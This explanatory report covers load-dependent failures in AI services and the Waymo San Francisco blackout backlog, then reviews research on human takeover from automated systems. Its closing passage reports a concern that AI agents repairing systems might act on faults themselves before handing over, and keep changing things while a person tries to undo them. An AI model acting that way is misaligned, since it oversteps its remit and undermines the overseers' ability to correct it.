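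Refusals and timeouts are well documented, for example in Anthropic's list of error codes. On Cloudflare's servers, hundreds of requests may share one chip's memory, and a bookkeeping error could make the server read another request's data. Cloudflare therefore built a check that cancels a request when the records don't match, so that the error causes a visible failure instead of a silent one. The check reduces speed by less than 1%.

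A provider can also shorten waits by having the model reason less. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how Anthropic did this in Claude Code, its programming tool. On March 4, 2026, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In its own tests, medium effort had given slightly weaker results and much shorter waits. Anthropic told users about the change inside the program, but they complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and the company restored the higher setting on April 7. The waits came from the model thinking for too long, and Anthropic doesn't attribute them to crowded servers. The case does show that a provider may trade quality for speed, and that most users keep the default setting.

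Cloudflare uses a version of GLM 5.2 with weights compressed from 8 bits per number to 4, which shrinks the model from 705 to 421 gigabytes. With 32 requests at once, the compressed version generated 27% more tokens per second. Its scores on a set of standard tests stayed within about 0.8 points of the larger version's. Most of these tests use short questions, so they provide little evidence about performance on long inputs or prompts with many instructions, where losses were largest in the earlier experiments.

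Cloudflare uses the 8-bit version to read prompts and the compressed version to write answers, because the compressed version is slower at reading. It chooses the version by the stage of the work, not by how busy the servers are. A provider could technically switch to a smaller or more compressed model only when demand rises, but it is unclear whether any large provider does.

Heavy load can also expose unintended faults. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* summarises a report by Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, whose servers handle hundreds of millions of requests from coding agents each day. Users of GLM-5 had complained of garbled text, repetition and strange characters during complex tasks, and the company linked these problems to high load. Unlike harmless rounding differences, garbled text is clearly worse output. However, this second-hand account is weak evidence of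 how often the problem occurred.

### The GPT-4o time-of-day study

Many users suspect that chatbots get worse at busy times. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for such a pattern. Between August 5 and October 31, 2025, they asked GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours and collected 6,930 answers. They used one fixed version of the model, then more than a year old, and kept the prompt and settings the same.

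The question came from the German Physics Olympiad and was about how long two batteries can power two light bulbs. It had four statements, only one of which was correct. The model earned a quarter of a point for each statement it judged correctly. Its scores averaged 0.632 and did not steadily rise or fall over the three months.

Tschisgale and Wulff averaged each group of ten answers and used Fourier analysis, which breaks measurements into regular waves of different lengths. They expected a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends, which would appear as waves of about 21 and 28 hours. They found six waves stronger than expected by chance, with lengths of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Together these explained 20.3% of the variance in the averages, and the score changed by 0.139 between their highest and lowest points.

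The 21.0-hour wave matches the prediction, but the 30.9-hour wave is almost three hours too long. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute this discrepancy to the limited resolution of their method.

Two calculations from the published figures suggest that the rhythm may be much weaker than 20%, or absent. The first concerns ordinary chance. The researchers set the temperature to 1, so the model chose its words partly at random, and single scores had a standard deviation of 0.260. Even without any rhythm, averages of ten such scores would have a variance of

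0.260² / 10 ≈ 0.0068

The six waves have a combined variance of about 0.0014. If that is 20.3% of the total, the total is about 0.0069. Random differences between individual answers would therefore account for almost all the variation in the averages, and little of it could be due to a rhythm.

Second, the analysis checked about 88 wave lengths and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, so chance alone would produce about four. Tschisgale and Wulff found six waves and don't mention correcting for the number of tests. Choosing the strongest waves after looking at all of them also exaggerates how much they explain.

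A small rhythm could still exist, but server load is only one possible cause, and Tschisgale and Wulff didn't measure it. They reason that more people use chatbots during working hours, and that a provider under heavy load might shorten prompts, send requests to a compressed model or restrict the words the model can choose from. For these methods they cite surveys of what engineers can do, and they have no evidence that OpenAI did any of it. They also acknowledge that a provider with customers in many time zones can move work between data centres, which would flatten the daily peaks.

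The study also used only one question. A model that gives varying answers to a question about light bulbs may answer consistently on other subjects. A convincing replication would use many questions and collect far more than ten answers each time. It would also record response times as a rough sign of load, and run a second model on a private server that nobody else uses. As Tschisgale and Wulff point out, the private model shouldn't show the rhythm if shared load causes it.

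### Anthropic's account of its 2025 faults

In the middle of the same three months, Anthropic was facing complaints that Claude had got worse. On September 17, 2025, it published an explanation saying that it never reduces the quality of its models "due to demand, time of day, or server load". It blamed three faults in its own systems, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes. One sent requests to the wrong servers, another corrupted the text that some models wrote, and the third came from an error in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips.

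The routing fault, the one that involves load, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different context window. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's explanation, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29 the company changed its load balancing, which is how it distributes requests among servers, and the fault began affecting more requests. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic's incident report for customers, *Model output quality* (2025), gives matching dates, with the impact increasing from August 29 until September 4.

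An average would have hidden much of this. Suppose the fault lowered accuracy from 90% to 70% on the requests it affected. Overall accuracy would have fallen by 0.16 percentage points when the fault affected 0.8% of requests, and by 3.2 points in the worst hour. A daily test could easily have missed both drops, although a person whose requests kept going to the wrong server would have noticed.

This episode is consistent with Anthropic's statement. The statement is about what the company chooses to do, and the fault was an accident. It spread because of a change to the system that distributes load. Heavy demand didn't cause it, and such a change can do harm even when demand is low. The statement is also consistent with the GPT-4o study, because that study tested another company's model and a daily rhythm in quality could arise without anyone deciding to lower it. For example, if a faulty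 group of servers received traffic only when the others were full, users would get worse answers at busy hours.

The statement also does not rule out trouble caused by demand. InfoQ quotes Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, as saying that the company had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August.

### What outsiders cannot check

Customers can see the text, the delay and any error message, but not how many other requests were in the batch, which chip did the work, what numerical precision it used or whether the request went to the right server. Anthropic's statement may well be true, but customers can't verify it.

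Anthropic's engineers had trouble finding the faults. Willison (2025) quotes their explanation that their tests didn't pick up the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited their access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Similarly, in 2026, neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's use of Claude Code at first reproduced users' complaints. Three changes had affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline.

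Fu and colleagues suggest that an outsider could send the same query many times and compare the outputs to detect a cheaper substitute model, and perhaps to estimate the batch size or the load. But rounding alone also changes the outputs, so an auditor would first need to know how much variation is normal for the model.

In the meantime, deployers can record the time, model version, effort setting, response time and result of every request, and later compare busy periods with quiet ones. They still won't know what happened inside the provider's servers. Deployers that run an open-weight model on their own machines can know that too, but they have to provide enough capacity for the busy hours.

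## A case in deployment: Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

A team of people can run out of capacity just as a server can. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had hundreds of driverless taxis in the affected area. So many of them sent requests for human help at once that the staff fell behind, and some cars stayed stopped at intersections until someone responded.

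Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. A car may also ask a remote assistance worker to confirm that it can go. The worker only advises, and the car still drives itself. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo said that these exchanges typically last only seconds and that the cars settle most of their questions before a worker replies. But Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's driverless taxi services, that the cars waited for a reply at dark intersections.

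Waymo had built the cars to handle dark traffic lights, and no single request was difficult. The delays occurred because more requests arrived at once than the team supporting the cars could answer promptly, which makes this a load-dependent failure.

### The afternoon and evening of December 20

The city's version of events is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency departments. This timeline combines it with Waymo's filing:

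| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark. Waymo reports no notable problems at them for several hours. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it. |
| about 3:00 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because some of its own facilities have lost power. City dispatchers begin calling its hotline for emergency services. |
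| about 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number, and replies take longer. |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and is stopped on the way by a disabled Waymo car. It arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for another fire. A Waymo car blocks one of their units. |
| about 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service and speeds up the removal of its cars. |
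| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day. |

The car at the substation and the first hotline calls came before the 5 pm surge, so the backlog can't explain every problem that day. The reports after 5:55 pm are less surprising, because suspending the service stopped only new trips. Cars already on the road still had to cross dark intersections to reach the depot.

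### Stops, cars and crossings

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least 120 seconds, or about 1.9 per car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. On a web page about a city hearing, it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which is almost twice as many as were in the area.

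Not all of the stops were due to dark traffic lights. Waymo says the total may include cars held up by congestion, erratic drivers or ordinary traffic. Under the CPUC's definition, a stop counts only if the car could not proceed without outside help, but Waymo argues that only an expert review of each stop could establish this. No figure for a normal Saturday is public, so the increase is unknown. As a rough comparison, the city recorded 42 separate incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, against six on the previous Saturday. City officials think 42 is too low because staff put emergencies before record-keeping.

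Waymo also reported that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Combining this figure with the number of stops wouldn't give a failure rate, because many stops may have happened away from dark signals. The figure is also a poor measure of delay, since a car that waited ten minutes for a reply and then crossed may count as a success. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Workers or emergency crews had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, including some where the car was parked out of the way of traffic.

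### The second queue

People who needed Waymo to move a car had to wait as well. City dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, and the city estimates that most of that time was spent on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the mayor eventually contacted the company directly. Waymo told the city hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline.

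Dispatchers were already receiving about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, and the fire department's calls rose by 58%. Every minute on hold took a dispatcher away from these calls. Stopped cars also blocked public transport vehicles at least seven times, delaying one by 41 minutes.

There had been an earlier warning on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

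### How a backlog grows

Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or the waiting times, so an invented example has to show how the queue works. Suppose that 40 workers take 30 seconds over each request. Each worker clears two requests a minute, and together they clear 80. If 100 arrive every minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 30 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait

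600 / 80 = 7.5 minutes

The wait reaches two minutes, the CPUC's threshold for a reportable stop, eight minutes after the surge begins. If requests fall to 40 a minute when the surge ends, the workers need another 15 minutes to clear the queue.

In a real fleet, the queue would eventually grow more slowly because a car waiting for a response doesn't send another request, but by then many cars would be stopped.

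Stationary cars can also create new work, because other driverless cars get stuck behind them and may ask for help in turn. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. He speculated that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause. For example, it makes sense to answer a car that is blocking five others before one that has waited longer. Waymo has not said in what order its staff answered requests.

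### Why average demand is a poor guide

Staffing for average demand plus some spare capacity works well as long as the cars need help at unrelated times. Suppose the fleet in the example has 4,000 cars and each requests help once every 100 minutes on average. That makes 40 requests a minute, half of what the workers can handle. If the requests are independent, the number per minute has a standard deviation of about √40 ≈ 6.3, so it stays between 27 and 53 about 95% of the time and would almost never reach the workers' limit of 80.

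A blackout removes that independence because one event makes all the cars uncertain at the same time. If each car sends a request every 40 minutes, 100 requests arrive every minute. If this happens for one hour a month, the monthly average rises only from 40 to about 40.1 requests a minute, and a manager who plans from the average will see no need for more staff.

Waymo told Markey that it tracks requests by city, time of day, and expected trips and mileage to make sure it has enough workers. Such forecasts can anticipate the requests on a Friday evening, but not a surge caused by a substation fire.

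Smaller outages give little warning either. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they worked well in smaller outages. The same would happen in the example:

| Cars affected by the blackout | Requests per minute | Can 40 workers keep up? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | yes |
| 1,000 | 55 | yes |
| 2,000 | 70 | yes |
| 3,000 | 85 | no |
| 4,000 | 100 | no |

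A company could get through many blackouts of the first two sizes and still be unprepared for the third.

Growth can increase the risk. When cars request help independently, a larger fleet needs proportionally less spare capacity, because random fluctuations in their requests partly cancel out. A growing company therefore has a reason to employ fewer workers per car. But when one event affects every car, the surge in requests grows in proportion to the fleet. Waymo says its cars need help less often per mile than they used to and that it will adjust its staffing accordingly. That is reasonable for ordinary days, but it could leave less capacity for an event like the blackout.

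### Who should have done what

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

Waymo had reasons for not immediately canceling trips and pausing service. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response program, told the city hearing that the company's protocol is to get riders to their destinations. The power company's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Cooper accepted responsibility for the poor communication with the city and called the delay unacceptable.

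Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup staff for catastrophic failures. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that she and Koopman favour extra permit requirements for large fleets. Koopman said that a company that handles a blackout badly should have to prove it can handle an earthquake.

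Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance, whose members compete with Waymo, doubted that any company could employ enough remote workers for unexpected emergencies. The example partly supports his objection. In it, handling 100 requests a minute takes at least 50 workers, but only 20 of them would be busy on an ordinary day, with 40 requests a minute. An earthquake could produce far more requests and might also cut the communication links that remote workers rely on.

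The city wants companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about them and test them in joint exercises. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, objected that first responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. City records show that first responders moved at least four cars, while Waymo knew of two.

Waymo says its cars are designed to find a safe place to pull over if they lose their connection to remote staff. On December 20, the connection apparently worked but replies were late, and some cars stayed where they were while they waited. Smith argues that a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, should not be classed as fully able to handle its own failures. If cars also pulled over after a short wait for a reply, a backlog would still delay passengers but would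 block fewer streets.

### What Waymo disclosed

On January 9, 2026, a judge asked Waymo's lawyer whether even the raw number of stopped vehicles was confidential. The lawyer said it was, because outsiders could combine it with public information to work out how the company uses its fleet (CPUC, *Prehearing Conference* transcript, 2026). Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily released the number of stops but reserved the right to keep such data secret in future.

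At the city hearing on March 2, Waymo still declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, when it would increase its capacity to respond, or how many remote workers it has relative to its fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), posted on February 17, had already reported about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide and a fleet of 3,000 cars, which is about 43 cars per worker. In its letter to Markey of the same date, Waymo gave similar figures but described "operator-to-vehicle ratios" as confidential.

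The average doesn't show how many workers were on duty on the evening of the blackout, how many were trained to handle these requests or how many were helping cars in other cities. More importantly, judging whether there are enough workers requires knowing the number of requests per car and the time each takes, as well as the ratio of workers to cars. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their cars need remote help, and its *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven refused to answer.

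Public information about the blackout isn't enough to estimate a load limit for Waymo's service. An estimate would require the number of requests, the number of workers and the waiting times at several levels of load, and the public doesn't have these figures for even one level. A single evening also can't show how often such failures happen or whether another company would have done better. The blackout does show that a service can work on ordinary days and in small outages but still fail when many cars need the same simple help. Waymo's own account supports this conclusion, although the company had reason to play the problem down.

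### Waymo's remedies

One of the two main changes Waymo reported in its January filing is an alert to managers when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. In the example, 100 requests are waiting after five minutes and 600 after 30, so an early response would make a large difference.

The company can also mark a region as having a blackout. With this information, the cars request confirmation less often. If marking the region cut the example's 100 requests a minute to 70, the same 40 workers could handle them without a lasting backlog.

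Fewer confirmations also mean fewer human checks. Waymo says the cars will cross dark intersections more decisively while remaining safe, but it hasn't published a comparison of crossings with and without confirmation. The marking is also specific to blackouts, so it would not reduce requests caused by a flood or earthquake debris.

At the hearing, Waymo described further steps, including more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Cooper said the company now keeps a line of communication open during large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

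A company can also reduce load by taking cars out of service. Zoox, a competitor owned by Amazon, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote workers are and will make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or move work to another center if needed. The company doesn't need to know in advance what will cause a surge. Zoox gave no figures on how well this approach works.

### New rules and later disruptions

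California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. Under the rules, described in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency area, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. The DMV can also limit the size of a company's fleet when safety requires it. The emergency provisions took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

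These rules address the long waits on the hotline, but California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that the department proposed them in April 2025 and finished consulting on a revised version two days before the blackout. The department's summary of the rules includes standards for the training and qualifications of remote workers, but no minimum number of workers and no limit on how long a car can wait for help.

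The CPUC has done less about the blackout, although the city asked it to make disaster planning an early priority. In May 2026, its staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and in August they approved the company's expansion into more of California. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) set the protest aside because the approval process doesn't cover such objections. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a ruling proposed in September, covers topics such as airports and permits but has no section on outages.

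There are no federal standards for remote assistance. Senator Markey has asked the national road safety regulator to investigate the practice (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

Waymo's cars have blocked San Francisco traffic again since the blackout, but for different reasons. Over the Fourth of July holiday, some ran out of charge (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). On November 18, several got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

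The flood offers limited evidence that Waymo now acts earlier. *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, an entry in The Machine Record's online register of incidents, reports that the company said it had followed the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 am. But a substation fire, unlike a storm, comes without warning. It is unclear whether any later blackout has tested the new alert or the marking of blackout regions.

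## Studies of people taking over from automated systems

When a system fails because of high load, the person who takes over does so when there is the most work. Suppose the emergency service's assistant has sorted a few reports at a time all morning, and then fails when fifty arrive together. The operator has to read them all, find the ones the assistant sorted wrongly, and deal with new ones as they come in. Because the operator has only been watching, they have to start from the beginning, whereas someone who had been sorting by hand would already know which reports were serious.

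### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this kind of takeover is hard. The paper is mainly about factories and chemical plants, where automatic controls run the process and a person steps in when something goes wrong. Its argument has three parts:

- **Skills fade without practice.** An experienced operator changes a process with a few smooth adjustments. Someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct the mistakes, which adds to the work.
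- **Knowledge of the current situation takes time to build.** Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who must act at once has to do so with very little information.
- **Takeovers happen at bad times.** Something is usually wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill than usual and less other work than usual.

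A takeover caused by high load makes the last problem worse, because the operator has more work than usual.

Watching the system closely is only a partial solution. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators write down the readings doesn't fix this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working.

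Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. Bainbridge therefore concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". By that standard, a language model that refuses an oversized batch is easier to supervise than one that returns a list that looks complete but is missing a few items.

*Ironies of Automation* argues from earlier research and reports no new experiment. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked for the same problems in more recent case studies and found that they persisted even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Because it relied on published cases, it couldn't show how common the problems are.

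### How long drivers take to respond

Driving is the best-studied example. A self-driving car reaches a situation it can't handle and sounds a takeover request, and researchers time how long the driver takes to brake, steer or press a button. The time budget is how long the driver has before the car hits something or the automation reaches its limit.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with a mean of 2.72 seconds. People took an average of 0.87 seconds in one study where they had to brake when they saw a red stop sign, and almost 20 seconds in another where they had a 60-second countdown.

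To find out what caused the differences, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study:

| Change | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone, tablet or other device | +1.33 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |

A slow response isn't always a bad one, because drivers with a larger time budget use the extra time to check the mirrors and adjust their position. Practice also affects responses, so the averages call for caution. Most of the studies tested each person several times, while a real driver may face a first takeover after months without one.

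An average is also a poor basis for a safety limit. Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, and the averages usually exclude people who didn't respond at all. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer (correlation 0.82), so a change that slows the typical driver probably slows the slowest ones even more. They warn against using their results to set a safe time budget. The range is wider still when nothing is urgent, with Eriksson and Stanton measuring takeovers of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the trade publication EE World.

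Nearly all these studies used simulators, where a crash hurts nobody. Real takeovers can also be hard to time. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that drivers often intervene without any request from the car, so there is no signal from which to measure their response time.

### Touching the controls and understanding the traffic

A driver can grip the wheel without knowing what is in the next lane. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, timed the two separately. They tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator. Some drove by hand, some watched the automation, and others read articles or played Tetris on a tablet until the car asked them to take over. These are the times by which 90% of the highly distracted drivers had completed each step:

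| Step | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 s |
| Had hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 s |
| Looked at a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s |

Some drivers were therefore in control before they had checked both the mirror and their speed. At the automated car's speed of 120 km/h, a driver covers about 230 metres in seven seconds and 500 metres in 15.

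Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, tested whether people understood the traffic around them, which a glance at a mirror doesn't prove. They showed 34 people animated videos, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a motorway with four or six other cars. After each video, the participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and said whether each was going faster or slower than their own. They placed the cars more accurately as the videos got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and then their accuracy levelled off. Their judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

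The participants were aged 20 to 31, were watching carefully from the start and didn't have to drive. A distracted driver might need longer, although one who only has to brake may not need to know the speed of every car. The test shows that someone can learn where things are much sooner than how they are changing. An operator who takes over a queue of emergency reports might similarly know how many are open but not which are getting worse.

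### Takeovers in heavier traffic

Traffic density is the closest thing in this research to input density. In one simulator experiment, 72 people each took over three times at 120 km/h, with a broken-down car blocking their lane and seven seconds to avoid it. The researchers changed the number of other vehicles on the road:

| Vehicles per kilometre | Average takeover time (standard deviation) | Average smallest time to collision |
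|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.57 s (1.02) | 2.77 s |
| 10 | 3.42 s (1.28) | 1.72 s |
| 20 | 3.51 s (1.20) | 1.59 s |

Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle if nothing changed. Drivers also crashed significantly more often in traffic. Traffic did not affect how quickly they put their hands on the wheel, which suggests that they spent the extra second looking and deciding.

Nearly all of the harm came from increasing traffic from zero to ten vehicles, and going from ten to 20 made no significant difference. Someone who had tested only the two busier conditions could have concluded that traffic has no effect.

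*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, found the opposite: takeover times were about 11% shorter for each step up in traffic volume, perhaps because drivers pay more attention on busy roads. The experiment is better evidence of cause because the same people drove with and without traffic, while a comparison across studies also reflects differences in roads, cars and instructions. The two results agree on safety, which matters more than speed. In the review, shorter times were associated with harsher braking and swerving and a moderate rise in crashes, so even if drivers respond faster in heavy traffic, they may not respond more safely.

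### How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can control effectively. The usual estimate is

fan-out = *N* / *I* + 1

where *N* (neglect time) is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance drops too far, and *I* (interaction time) is how long the person needs to put it right. If a delivery robot works for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is 9 / 1 + 1 = 10. The person helps each robot in turn and gets back to the first one just as it needs help again.

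Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, measured this with simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. They gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone could manage, and counted how many were working at a typical moment. Eight people took part in each competition, with cash prizes for the winners, because some people in earlier trials had collected their pay without seriously trying. The robots differed in how they dealt with obstacles:

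| Type of robot | More obstacles | Fewer obstacles | More obstacles, smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off and continues | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a route around it | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

Fan-out therefore depends on the conditions as well as the machine. One person kept nine of the best robots busy in the easier maze but only five in the harder one. A company that based its staffing on easy conditions would have too few people in hard ones, when the machines need more help.

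Olsen and Wood had first tried to measure neglect time by letting robots run with nobody in charge, but the figures were much too high. People in the experiment often stepped in early because they saw a robot heading for a dead end, or gave it short trips because they didn't trust it with long ones. A developer who reports how long an AI agent can run alone is measuring something similar, which could overstate how long users will leave it alone.

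The formula also assumes that the person works without a pause. In the example, ten robots that each need one minute in every ten would keep the person busy 100% of the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance dropped significantly when operators were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the person should supervise at most seven robots.

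### When several machines need help together

The formula works best when the machines need help at different times. If all ten robots stop at the same moment, the first gets help at once, the second waits one minute and the last waits nine. The average wait is 4.5 minutes, even though the formula allows up to ten robots. Waymo's remote staff faced the same problem on a larger scale during the San Francisco blackout.

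Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time, *W*, to the estimate:

fan-out = *N* / (*I* + *W*) + 1

If each robot in the example waits an average of two minutes for its minute of help, the fan-out falls from 10 to 4 (9 / 3 + 1).

They then measured waiting in an experiment. Twelve people, most of them military officers or trainees, each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Each person did an easier session, with seven events that required a change of plan, and a harder one with 13. A drone could wait because the person was busy with another, or because nobody had noticed that it needed help. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while unnoticed problems lasted 264 seconds on average. (The simulation ran several times faster than a real mission, so the comparison between the two figures means more than the figures themselves.)

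Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. A staffing plan based on a queue formula leaves out silent failures, because the formula counts only the requests that people know about.

Changing the order in which a person helps the machines can recover some capacity. In simulations, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that robots surveyed an area much faster when they were helped in a better order than first come, first served. It also found that the largest workable team was never smaller than the fan-out estimate. This seems to contradict Cummings and Mitchell, probably because it comes from mathematics and simulation, while their estimate fell mostly because real people failed to notice problems.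 Their twelve participants are too few to show how large that loss is in general.

### Warnings, false alarms and displays of confidence

Earlier warnings help people understand what they are taking over. In one experiment, 50 people played a game on a tablet while the car drove. Those warned four seconds before taking over looked at 29% of the places where a hazard might be hidden, while those warned six seconds before looked at 47%. Lu and colleagues describe another experiment, by Samuel and colleagues, that compared warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds. Drivers needed at least eight seconds of warning to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as when they had been driving all along.

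The form of the warning matters less, as long as people notice it. In a handful of studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone. Response times barely changed when the sound also indicated the direction of the danger. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training drivers would do more good than inventing new kinds of warning.

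A warning about future load can even do harm. Cummings and Mitchell gave each participant one of four displays. The first was a plain table, and the second was a timeline of each drone's tasks. The third was a timeline that also highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested schedule changes. The fourth armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the participant objected within 30 seconds.

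In the harder session, people using the display that predicted busy periods kept adjusting the schedule to remove predicted problems, and missed problems that drones already had. Their drones waited in the queue significantly longer than those of people using the simple timeline or the automatic system. Only three people used each display, so the finding isn't settled, but it suggests that designers should pair a load forecast with a simple action, such as pausing new work, instead of leaving operators to work out their own solution.

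False alarms are a further difficulty because overload is rare. Suppose a monitor detects 99% of the hours in which a system is overloaded and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. If the system is overloaded in one hour out of 1,000, then in 100,000 hours the monitor gives 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones. About 10 in 11 alarms are false, and an operator who learns this has good reason to respond slowly.

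The takeover times above may be too optimistic for a system with unreliable alarms, because Kuehn and colleagues told their participants that the car would recognise every situation it couldn't handle, and it did so with no false alarms. Bainbridge also warned against staging extra failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system.

A display of the system's confidence could show the operator that the task is getting harder, without the system having to choose between sounding an alarm and staying silent. The closest evidence in the meta-analysis comes from lights at the edge of the driver's view that show the state of the automation or the surroundings, which had almost no effect on takeover time. A confidence display might still help people decide when to rely on the system, which takeover time doesn't measure. But if a model's stated confidence stays high while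 its accuracy falls under load, the display will encourage operators to trust the model when they should be checking its work.

### Supervising AI agents and reviewing their output

Many office workers now supervise AI agents much as the people in these experiments supervised robots. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to this work, in which agents do the tasks and a person is supposed to watch and step in if something goes wrong.

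Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, worries that agents used to repair companies' computer systems will make some faults worse before a person takes over. Supporters of the idea expect the agents to call a person when they meet a problem they can't solve, but Hochstein worries that they will try to fix it first. The person would then have to understand both the original problem and everything the agents had changed. The agents might even keep making changes while the person was trying to undo them.

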